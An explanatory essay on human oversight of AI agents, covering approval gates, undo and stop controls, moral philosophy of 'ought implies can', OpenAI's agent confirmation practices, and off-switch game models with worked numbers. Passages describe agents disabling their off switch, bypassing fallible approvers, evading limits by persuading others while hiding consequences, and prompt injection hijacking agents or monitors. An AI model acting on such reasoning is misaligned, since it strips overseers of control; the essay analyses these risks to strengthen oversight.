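# Approval gates, reversibility and interruptibility in AI agents: do they let people oversee?

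## What a person needs in order to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending email, with limited step-by-step direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who is supposed to oversee it. Principals hand over a task and many of the decisions about how to do it, but they usually remain answerable for the result. Designers therefore build in ways for the principal to stay in charge. Three are common: the agent asks before it does something consequential, the principal can undo what it has done, and the principal can stop it. Whether these measures let people oversee an agent depends partly on engineering. It also depends on an older question in moral philosophy, about how able a person must be to do something before others can expect it of them.

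Someone with twelve thousand messages in their mailbox might tell an agent to clear out the newsletters, archive anything older than two years and answer the outstanding invitations, and then go to make lunch. The agent's language model turns this request into a plan and carries it out through tool calls, which are short structured requests that name an operation, such as "search", "delete" or "send", and give its details. Ordinary software runs each operation on the mail server and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next one.

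The owner never said whether a receipt from an online shop counts as a newsletter, so the agent will decide, perhaps four hundred times. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer on supervising agents, say that the user is delegating discretion as well as action. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap, and they expect failures in it as an ordinary part of using agents. They expect better agents to fail less often, but they also expect the remaining failures to be harder to notice.

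### Before, during and after

An approval gate is a point at which the agent cannot proceed until someone or something approves the next action. A permission prompt is an approval gate in the form of a request for a person to allow or refuse one action. In the mailbox case, the owner's phone might show the agent's request to delete 412 messages, with buttons to allow or refuse it.

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can restore the state before an action, including how much effort or money that takes and how long it remains possible. It varies even within a single mailbox. The owner can move an archived message back with a click. She can recover a deleted message until the mail service empties the trash folder, but after that she may not be able to. She cannot take back a reply that has gone out. If the agent has declined a wedding invitation on her behalf, she can write again to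 say that she is coming. This is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it, as a refund offsets a purchase. Compensation can have a deadline too. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

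Interruptibility means that someone can halt a running agent promptly and leave things in a safe state. A stop command that takes ten minutes to work is not much use if the agent finishes in five. A command that works immediately may still cause problems if it stops the agent halfway through a round of replies, leaving some guests believing that dinner is on Friday and others that it is on Saturday.

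An approval gate works before an action, interruption works during a run of actions, and reversal works afterwards. Safety engineers similarly distinguish proactive barriers, which prevent an unwanted event, from reactive barriers, which limit its consequences. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, apply this distinction to autonomous machines. These stages are not fully separate. If the owner stops the agent after 150 of 412 deletions, the stop prevents the other 262, but only an undo can restore the first 150. That undo is possible only if somebody arranged beforehand for deleted messages to go to a trash folder instead of being permanently erased.

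A principal's oversight capacity is whatever she needs in order to notice, judge, prevent, stop or repair what an agent does. Approval gates, reversibility and interruptibility can supply some of this capacity, but none of them is oversight in itself. They cannot give her, for example, an hour to read or the knowledge that one of the senders is a lawyer with a deadline.

### Ought implies can

Suppose an agent's tool call permanently deletes forty messages from the owner's solicitor in less than a second, while the owner is in the kitchen. Few people would say that she had a duty to stop it. The principle behind this judgement is "ought implies can", which means that a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. Philosophers associate the principle with Kant, but *Ought Implies Can*, a short scholarly summary on PhilPapers, records that the attribution is disputed and that critics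 have attacked the principle from many directions since the 1960s.

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a precise version of it. A person can be obligated to do something at a given time only if she has both the ability and the opportunity to do it then. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge, including knowing how to do the thing. Opportunity means being in a situation where she can use that ability. A strong chess player, for example, has no opportunity to beat someone who refuses to play. The owner in the kitchen lacks the opportunity to stop the deletion. An owner who watches the deletions scroll past without knowing how to cut off the agent's access lacks the ability.

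The argument has three steps. If a person has an obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it. Reasons for action concern potential actions, just as reasons for belief concern potential beliefs. Her potential actions are limited to what she can do. Together, these steps imply the principle that a person can do whatever she has an obligation to do. Vranas grants that the second step may be even more controversial than the conclusion, and spends most of the paper answering six objections, three of which rest on proposed counterexamples.

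One objection to the principle that inability cancels a duty is that it seems to let people escape their duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them. The owner could give the agent every permission it asks for, switch off her phone and claim that she had no duty to prevent what followed. Vranas answers with the case of a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine o'clock but boards a plane to Seattle at half past eight. By three minutes to nine he cannot get to the wedding in time, so he no longer has an obligation to be there. But at half past eight he still had that obligation, along with an obligation to avoid anything that would make him fail to meet it, and he violated the second by boarding. He also acquires new obligations, such as an obligation to apologise. The owner is in much the same position. She had no duty to stop the deletion when it happened, but she may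 well have done wrong earlier by making herself unable to stop it.

Another difficulty is that Vranas uses "can" very broadly. It covers things that a person is psychologically "unable" to bring herself to do, provided that she has the skills, the physical capacity and the knowledge. Nicotine addicts can refrain from smoking in this sense, since they do refrain on aeroplanes. By the same standard, an owner who has answered ninety-nine harmless prompts can still read the hundredth with care. The principle therefore rules out a duty to stop an agent that nobody could have stopped, but it allows demands that almost everyone in the owner's place would fail to meet.

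This is a reason to treat ability as a matter of degree as well. Gilabert's *Justice and Feasibility* (2017) is about social justice, but it distinguishes two senses of ability that also apply here. In the binary sense, a person either has the power to bring something about or does not, while in the scalar sense she has it with some probability, which depends on her circumstances and on how hard she finds it to form the intention and keep to it. On this view, only strict inability cancels a duty, but low odds still matter to a responsible choice among plans. Someone deciding whether to rely on the owner's attention at the hundredth prompt should care more about how likely careful reading is than about whether it is possible.

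Bradley argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that the meaning of "ought" shifts with context and that "ought implies can", though it seems compelling, is false in many contexts, so philosophers cannot in general appeal to it in their arguments. If that is right, the owner's inability to stop the deletion in the kitchen case does not by itself show that she had no duty to stop it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set out three widely accepted conditions for blaming someone who fails in an obligation: she is a moral agent, she had causal control over what happened, and she knew, or should have known, that it was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences. The owner had no causal control over a deletion that was over before she could see it, so she is excused whether or not "ought" implies "can".

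### The duty to create the capacity

Excusing the owner does not bring back the solicitor's letters. If the company that built the agent relied on her to catch such mistakes, but she had no way to catch them, her oversight did not reduce the risk.

"Ought implies can" shows only that a person who lacks the capacity to intervene has no duty to do so. We need another premise to conclude that whoever relies on human oversight has a secondary duty to create the capacity for it first.

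Veluwenkamp and Hindriks supply the missing premise with an argument about risk. They say that an agent, human or artificial, has a control gap when its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate, where moral control means responding suitably to moral reasons. An agent that can delete any message but cannot reliably tell a solicitor's letter from a shoe advertisement has such a gap. Control gaps expose other people to morally unacceptable risks, so there is a duty to avoid or close them, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the duty of moral control. They class it as second-order because it is a duty to ensure that an agent is in a position to fulfil its other duties. They credit the philosopher Robert Goodin with the underlying idea that someone with an obligation should make sure they are in a position to meet it.

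Jeroen van den Hoven had earlier applied Goodin's work to computing. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he worries that people who rely on computers for their judgements may lose the ability to think for themselves about what is right and to account for what they did. He therefore assigns users, as well as IT professionals, a "meta-task responsibility", a higher-order responsibility to make sure they can adequately fulfil their lower-order ones.

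Veluwenkamp and Hindriks separate operators, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make its activity possible. When the agent is artificial, the duty of moral control falls on its enablers. In their example, safety officers and facility managers at an industrial plant neglect some crucial safety measures, a machine fails and a worker is injured. The people running the machines contributed to the accident but are excused, because putting those measures in place was the job of the officers and managers, who are to blame. In the mailbox case, the owner is closest to an operator, while the company that built the agent and the provider of the mail service are enablers. If the stop button does not stop anything, the builder has been at fault since the button shipped, because a control gap can exist for years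 without causing an accident.

The owner bears some responsibility, and van den Hoven seems right to include users. She chose to connect the agent to her real mailbox, and she could have looked for the stop button before lunch. Gilabert describes "dynamic duties" to expand one's own ability to do what justice requires over time. In her case, a modest version of such a duty would be to learn how the agent works before trusting it with twelve thousand messages. But however diligent she is, she cannot produce a log that the builder never wrote. Duties of this kind should fall mostly on builders and the organisations that put agents into use, because they have most of the power to act on them. Shavit and colleagues warn that if nobody settles who is responsible, each party that could have prevented a harm can point at another, and the blame may land on one that could not reasonably have prevented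 it.

The secondary duty, like any other, must be possible to fulfil. An agent may act too fast or in too many places for any person to follow, so that nobody can create the capacity to oversee it. The duty still holds in that case because, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out, enablers can also close a control gap by lowering the risk until less control is enough. The builder could leave out the permanent-delete operation, or let the agent work on a copy of the mailbox in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which an agent can act freely because its actions cannot reach anything outside. The builder may not leave the risk as it is and rely on the owner as the safeguard without giving her the means to control the agent.

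### Four conditions for effective oversight

What would she need? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give an answer that draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They take the reduction of risk as the main purpose of oversight and ask when a person can serve it. Their proposal is that someone is effective in overseeing a system if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. (In the definitions that follow, "agent" has its philosophical sense and refers to the human being who oversees.)

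Causal power is the "power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". The overseer must be able to make a difference to the system or its effects. How much of a difference depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, which only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that malfunctions. An option that is real but unattractive still counts. In the mailbox, the owner has causal power if refusing a deletion prevents it, if pressing stop halts the deletions already in the queue, or if she can get the messages back. She has a pseudo-option if pressing stop merely closes the chat window while the mail server works through the rest of the list. She may also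 lack causal power if the stop button is available for only a split second, because she may be unable to press it in time.

Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need to know what the system is doing and what state it is in, what the risks are, which interventions are available, what each would lead to, and which result would be best. This knowledge need not be perfect. A mailbox owner needs to know which 412 messages the agent is about to delete and whether they will go to the trash folder or be erased permanently, but she doesn't need to understand how a language model works. Some of what she needs to know is not technical. If this is a work mailbox and her employer must keep certain correspondence, she cannot see the risk unless she knows about that rule, however clear the screen is. If the agent has already filed half of the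 messages, she should also know what state they would be in if she stopped it.

Self-control means that the overseer can "decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and then follow through. Exhaustion, intoxication or the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles when so little happens that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering, and they count such oversight as ineffective. Here their account requires more than "ought implies can" does. An owner who approves the hundredth deletion without reading it could have read it, in Vranas's sense. But if the run of prompts would wear down any normal person's attention, she lacks the self-control that effective oversight needs. This decline in attention from answering many approval requests, most of them harmless, is called approval fatigue. Speed alone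 does not remove self-control. On this account, a worker who slams the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures someone, has still made a decision.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. People can lack such intentions without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe role conflicts, such as that of a hiring manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the strongest candidates. The mailbox owner has a similar but smaller conflict, because she is supposed to check the agent's work and also wants the mailbox empty by two o'clock. An assistant who minds the mailbox for someone else may care even less about what disappears from it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which uses the four conditions to guide interface designers, concedes that design may not prevent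 people with conflicting interests or ill intent from overseeing badly. It adds that work people find motivating and satisfying could make fitting intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues hold a person morally responsible for reducing a risk if the person meets the first three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control). For them, effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An owner who lacks any of the first three conditions is therefore neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible when oversight fails. This agrees with the argument from "ought implies can", which has a different starting point.

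The definitions use vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, because the amount of knowledge and control a person needs differs between a mailbox and a hospital. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call a person simply "effective" when she is effective enough for the setting. But they don't specify how much is enough, and a builder could exploit that gap by declaring almost any arrangement sufficient.

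*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later framework that shares two contributors with the earlier one, offers a partial remedy. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, and it assesses effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Builders can be held accountable for these results, but the results are weak evidence about a single case. If the agent happens to do well, an owner who meets none of the four conditions can get the same result as one who meets them all. The four conditions are therefore better for judging whether a particular person could have overseen a particular run.

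### Formal oversight and a fair chance

Oversight is formal when the principal has a control, such as a button, a prompt or an undo command, and permission to use it. The principal has a fair chance to oversee when an ordinary person in that position could use the control well. A list of features is usually enough to establish formal oversight, but establishing a fair chance requires looking at the person's situation, including what the screen shows her, how long she has, how many requests came before this one and what happens after she presses the button.

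In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders most often emphasised intervention, and at times control, and played down knowledge and observation. Builders have economic reasons for this. Passi and Singh say that a confirmation prompt tends to take less effort to build than a record of the agent's work that people can understand, and that the market often rewards seamless completion over work that a person can inspect. They think knowledge and observation should come first, because a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Gaube and colleagues describe the worst outcome as an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so.

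Two mailbox agents could both be advertised as having approval, undo and a stop button. The first shows its owner the prompt "Allow mail action?" six hundred times, restores deleted messages one at a time, and goes on deleting for a while after she presses stop. The second shows her a single list grouped by sender, with the doubtful cases at the top. It moves deleted messages to a folder that is kept for thirty days, and when she presses stop, it halts before the next message and records where it got to. Both agents have the advertised features, but an ordinary owner would have a fair chance of overseeing only the second.

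Because the standard refers to an ordinary person, a builder cannot defend the first agent by finding one unusually patient customer who reads all six hundred prompts. By the same standard, an owner who had a clear list, plenty of time and a working button, but approved everything because she could not be bothered, had a fair chance and wasted it. A fair chance therefore corresponds roughly to the first three Sterz conditions, at a level an ordinary person could sustain. The fourth is largely up to the owner, unless her employer has given her a reason to approve things without checking them, for instance by measuring how fast she clears the queue.

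Giving a person a fair chance to oversee an agent also adds friction. If the owner must read twelve thousand subject lines before the agent may touch anything, she can oversee it very well, but it saves her little work. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value when users have to review every action, and they see the design problem as deciding when and where friction belongs. The mailbox is a fairly easy case, because the handful of replies that the owner cannot take back need her attention more than the hundreds of newsletters that can be recovered from the trash for a month.

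## OpenAI's 2023 proposals and how its own agents ask for approval

In December 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published proposals for overseeing AI agents in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, the white paper with the Japanese cheesecake example. At the time, Shavit and colleagues wrote that systems like GPT-4 completed only a limited range of real-world tasks. OpenAI then released Operator, which used a web browser on its user's behalf, in January 2025, ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and the always-on personal agents it calls dots in September 2026. It seems fair to compare these products with OpenAI's own proposals, although Shavit and colleagues offered the proposals as a starting point for discussion, not as promises.

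### Developer, deployer and user

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties who influence what an agent does. The model developer trains the AI model, which largely determines what the agent can do and how it tends to behave. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, including writing the model's standing instructions, connecting it to tools and designing what the user sees. The user starts a particular run and sets its goals. One company can fill two of these roles, and several companies can share the same role. When a software firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's model and tools, OpenAI is the developer, OpenAI and the firm are both deployers, and the customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

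In the cheesecake example, each party could have prevented the purchase of the plane ticket. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked it from acting without explicit approval, the user could have declined to let an unreliable agent buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they do not specify who. They think more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, and on the company if it markets the agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

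OpenAI both develops and deploys its consumer agents, so any duty that users cannot reasonably carry falls mostly on the company. It cannot shift responsibility for the model to an outside supplier.

### What the white paper proposes

The white paper's first reason for human approval is that testing has limits. An agent often has to get a long sequence of actions right, so errors that are rare at each step can become likely over the whole run, and deployers cannot foresee every situation it will meet. While these limits remain, Shavit and colleagues expect deployers and users to rely more on measures such as human approval for high-stakes actions. They give the example of a large, irreversible financial transaction, which may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of a mistake.

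The deployer has to give the user enough context to understand what she is approving. Shavit and colleagues admit that this gets harder when she has many decisions to make, because she must make each one quickly. They ask whether a minimum review time could keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", and how anyone could evaluate whether human oversight is meaningful, but they answer neither question. They also leave open which actions need approval. That might depend on how reliable the model has proved at a task, or some actions, such as forming a legal contract, might always require a person's approval.

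Shavit and colleagues suggest barring agents from some actions, such as controlling weapons. Deployers could also make agents "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them. The developer can build such limits into the model, the deployer can program them into the product, and the user can set some of her own. An agent might still get around these limits. If it is allowed to send email, it could persuade someone to take an action it is barred from taking, while hiding the likely consequences from the user. Shavit and colleagues therefore want deployers to confine an agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels. They also suggest sandboxes, though they doubted that those available in 2023 could contain a highly capable agent.

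Users will never be asked to approve much of what an agent does, so its default behaviour matters too, and the developer is mainly responsible for that. Users will not state all their preferences, so the agent needs sensible assumptions, such as that people would rather it didn't spend their money. Without more specific guidance, it could choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that developers and deployers get agents to ask when they are unsure what the user wants, especially if the answer would change what they do. But frequent questions make an agent tiresome to use, and the answers may be private. It is also unclear who should be responsible for bad defaults when the developer never meant the model for that kind of agent.

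The deployer should give the user a ledger of the actions an agent takes without approval. Keeping a ledger hardly slows the agent down, so it can cover many more actions than approval can. Shavit and colleagues add that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need her approval. This seems to me the most useful sentence in the white paper for a designer.

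In the mailbox, the agent could archive an old message without asking and record it in the ledger, but it should wait for the owner's approval before replying to the wedding invitation.

A ledger is more useful if it also gives the agent's reasons, but these are less reliable than the record of its actions. Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. Shavit and colleagues point to early work in which models sometimes did not rely on the reasoning they had written, and they expect chains of thought to grow too long for users to follow. An agent asked afterwards to justify what it did is likely to invent an explanation. A second AI system could read the logs for the user, but an input that hijacks the first system might also hijack the second.

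In the white paper, Shavit and colleagues give the deployer the first duty for stopping an agent, which is to make sure that the user can shut it down gracefully at any time. The user should also be able to withdraw a single permission, such as the agent's access to her financial credentials. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance in case it is stopped partway through a task. If the user stops it after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, for example, a script could tell the two invitees that the meeting may not take place. They ask whether users should approve an action only if it comes with such a fallback. They also note that fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complex, and that carrying one out might itself require an agent.

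The agent should not be able to obstruct its shutdown, and any agents it has started should stop too. When the user is unable or unwilling to stop an agent that is doing harm, the deployer or data centre operator could step in, and either might bear some responsibility for significant harm it could have stopped. To step in, they would need to know roughly which agents they are running, which creates a privacy problem.

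### Confirmation and watching in 2025

Operator looked at web pages and clicked, typed and scrolled as a person would. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, obtained its system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces the passage on confirmations. That passage instructed the model to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as purchases, messages, appointments, deletions, edits to data and moving files. It also instructed the model not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

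This rule also covers actions with lower stakes than those that concerned Shavit and colleagues, such as moving a file, which people can usually undo. It mostly fits their condition about reversibility, because a cart is easy to empty but an order may be hard to cancel. But it does not specify how often an agent should ask while it clears out a mailbox, since four hundred deletions could count as one task with one final step or as four hundred tasks.

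Users of the early Operator had good reason to check its work. Keegan reports in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer* that early tests found errors with real consequences 13% of the time. Examples included an email sent to the wrong recipient and an incorrect reminder to take medication.

For a later version of Operator, which used its o3 model, OpenAI combined confirmations with refusal of the highest-risk tasks and a "Watch Mode" on high-risk websites such as email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on the next product, explains how Watch Mode worked there. Watch Mode came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the agent paused. This resembles the white paper's time-out, but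 the user's absence, rather than a clock, triggers the pause.

With Watch Mode on, the mailbox agent would have paused soon after its owner went to make lunch. The pause might have saved the solicitor's letters, but she would have had to sit and watch the agent work, which is much of what she wanted to avoid. Futurism compared using Operator to supervising a grandparent on Facebook, and quoted a user who found it "simply too slow". A person can at least follow an agent that slow, but Watch Mode could only check for signs that the user was present, not whether they were reading the screen.

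Watch Mode paused the agent without relying on the model to identify the need, but confirmations depended on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before it finalised actions that affect the world, and had given o3 Operator extra training on when to confirm and when to refuse. A model trained this way can still act without approval if it fails to recognise that an action calls for confirmation, so a trained habit of asking is not strictly an approval gate.

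When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it also told users they could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop a task at any point. These controls meet the white paper's basic requirement for an off switch.

### How often the agents asked

Because so much depended on the model asking, OpenAI measured "confirmation recall", the percentage of relevant actions for which the agent correctly asked the user to confirm first. OpenAI reported it for ChatGPT agent and both versions of Operator, and tested ChatGPT agent separately on three kinds of critical action. It also measured how often each agent refused financial tasks that it was not supposed to carry out at all.

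| Test (July 2025) | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before a relevant action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Asked before editing permissions, for example on a cloud document | 100.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Asked before sending a high-stakes communication | 99.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Asked before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% | not reported | not reported |
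| Refused a high-stakes financial task, such as an account transfer | 89.0% | 92% | 98% |

At face value, a recall of 91.0% means that ChatGPT agent skipped about one confirmation in eleven. If a task contained ten relevant actions and the misses were independent, the agent would ask before every one of them only about 39% of the time. OpenAI says the true recall was higher, because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as failures. The results for critical actions are much better, which suggests that most of the real misses involved less serious actions.

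OpenAI does not give the number of cases behind these percentages. The 99.9% score for high-stakes communications implies several hundred trials, if each was scored pass or fail. In a related test, OpenAI manually tried only eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight.

Recall penalizes missed requests for approval but not needless ones. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its user would soon lose patience. A request also counts in full if the user approves it without reading it. Recall is therefore little help in judging approval fatigue or in answering the white paper's question of whether the oversight is meaningful.

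The refusal figures concern actions that OpenAI wanted to rule out entirely. ChatGPT agent scored 89%, below o3 Operator's 98%. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these actions, as it did to ask for confirmation, but it enforced some other limits outside the model, so they do not depend on the model's judgement. It blocked certain websites, and at launch it allowed the agent's terminal, a tool for running code, to make network requests only to download images or certain datasets. These restrictions resemble the network controls that Shavit and colleagues recommended.

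The 2025 results are not evidence of how often OpenAI's current agents ask for approval. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks and to a cloud browser for supported websites.

### Dots and the absent user

OpenAI designed Watch Mode on the assumption that the user should be present for sensitive work, but it built its agents called dots for people who are doing something else. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can work towards its user's goals around the clock. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI was rolling dots out on its Pro and Business Premium plans, with a beta for Enterprise customers.

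Reynar also quotes OpenAI's account of what a dot does when its user is not working with it, which OpenAI calls proactive research. The dot reads through the apps the user has connected and looks for ways to help, using read-only tools, which cannot change data. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

This arrangement suits a user who wants to go and make lunch better than Watch Mode does. The dot can keep reading while she is away, and she can come back to a proposal instead of a paused agent or an emptied mailbox. Reading also leaves nothing to undo, but it carries some risk because an email may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in content for the agent to find. A dot that has read one might propose something that serves the attacker, and the user would then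 have to notice this when she reviews the proposal.

The read-only limit applies to this background research. For work the user assigns, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a more flexible system, in which the user defines what dots may do on their own. She can set preferences through a feature called Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. In 2025 OpenAI had largely decided for its users when an agent should ask. With Custom Rules, users make more of that decision themselves, which suits people with different needs, but they must foresee which actions will matter. The mailbox owner did not think to say whether a receipt counts as a newsletter, so she probably would not have written a rule about it.

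OpenAI placed a stricter control on purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026 for US Pro subscribers. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the check applies to each purchase. A model cannot supply its user's face or fingerprint, so this is much closer to a true approval gate than the trained confirmations of 2025. It would also have given the cheesecake user a good chance of noticing the ticket to Japan, since she would have seen the item and its price before paying. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time. Some retailers and service providers have banned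 AI agents from their platforms, a less selective form of the control the airline could have used.

OpenAI also sells workspace agents, which people build for use within an organisation. Businesses can switch off more approvals in these agents. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that actions that write data require human approval by default, but that an agent's author can configure this. If the author is a colleague who has turned off approval for deletions, the mailbox owner loses that protection without having chosen to, and perhaps without knowing. In the white paper's terms, the author has taken on part of the deployer's role, including some of the duty to tell her that approval is off.

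OpenAI has replaced many human approvals in its coding agent, Codex, with an automated reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions that use the reviewer stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

Shavit and colleagues allowed for this kind of loosening when they suggested that the need for approval might depend on a model's reliability. They also warned that competition could push companies to adopt agents without vetting them properly, because an agent may succeed on average and still fail in rare but important cases. A user cannot judge from confirmation recall whether it is safe to turn a confirmation off, because she would need to know how often the agent's proposed actions are wrong, how bad the errors are and whether she could reverse them.

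## Two mathematical models of agents that can be stopped

Whether asking for approval is worthwhile also depends on how often an agent's proposals are wrong and how much harm the errors do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses these quantities in a small mathematical model of when an AI agent has an incentive to leave its own off switch alone. An agent with a fixed goal usually has an incentive to disable the switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off.

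A second model from 2016 concerns agents that learn by trial and error, and whether stopping them distorts what they learn.

### The off-switch game

The game has one human, one agent and one possible action. The action's value to the human, U, is positive if it would leave her better off and negative if worse off. She knows U, but the agent only has beliefs about how likely each value is. The agent's only aim is to get the best result for her.

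The agent moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the human and yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the agent off, which yields 0. Waiting is a minimal approval gate. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress that the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

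Suppose first that she judges perfectly, so she approves the action when U is zero or more and refuses it otherwise. If the agent defers to her, the result is the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). Since the agent doesn't know U, it has to average over its beliefs, weighting each possible result by its probability. This average is the expected value, written E. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0.

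Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same holds for the averages, so deferring is never worth less than acting or switching off. It is worth more than either if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. This remains true when the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, although the advantage is small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a rational person's decision.

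Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mailbox agent proposes to delete a batch of old messages permanently. With probability 0.6 the batch is all junk and deleting it is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.4 it contains letters she needs, and deleting it is worth -20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the owner judges perfectly, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she approves the deletion when the batch is all junk and refuses it otherwise.

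### An approver who makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner approves 95% of the good batches but also 85% of the bad ones, perhaps because she has already answered many prompts. These rates are invented too, and only experiments with people can supply real ones. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 - 0.4 × 0.85 × 20 = 5.7 - 6.8 = -1.1.

| The agent's choice | Average result if the batch is good | Average result if the batch is bad | Expected value |
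|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | -20 | -2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to the fallible owner | +9.5 | -17 | -1.1 |

Asking her is still better than not asking. On average, refusing bad batches prevents a loss of 1.2, while mistakenly refusing good ones forfeits only 0.3. But asking is worse than switching the agent off and leaving the mailbox alone. If she still approves 95% of the good batches, asking is better than switching off only if she approves fewer than about 71% of the bad ones (5.7 / 8 = 0.7125). A builder who compares the gate only with an agent that never asks will therefore count it as an improvement, even though the owner would be better off if the agent could not delete anything permanently.

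Wängberg and colleagues derive the general formula behind this calculation. It works for any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. Its only inputs are the probability that the action is good, the average gain and loss, and the approval rates for good and bad actions.

When the agent is more reliable, deferring to the owner can be worse than acting without asking. Suppose that 95% of the agent's batches are good and the owner is as fallible as before. Acting without asking is now worth 8.5, and deferring to her is worth about 8.2. She sees so few bad batches that catching 15% of them gains only 0.15, while her mistaken refusals lose 0.475. An agent that maximised expected value would therefore bypass her. For asking to remain worthwhile, a better agent needs a better approver.

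Deferring to a human can be only slightly better than acting without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is between -10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she prefers. If the answer Rob hears misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better to book without asking. Alice might misspeak or deceive herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her.

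Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still do as it liked, hearing it would never lower the expected value of the decision. Deferring means giving up the option to overrule her, so the comparison with free information holds only while her answers are reliable. However, Alice has little oversight of an agent that hears her refusal and books the hotel anyway.

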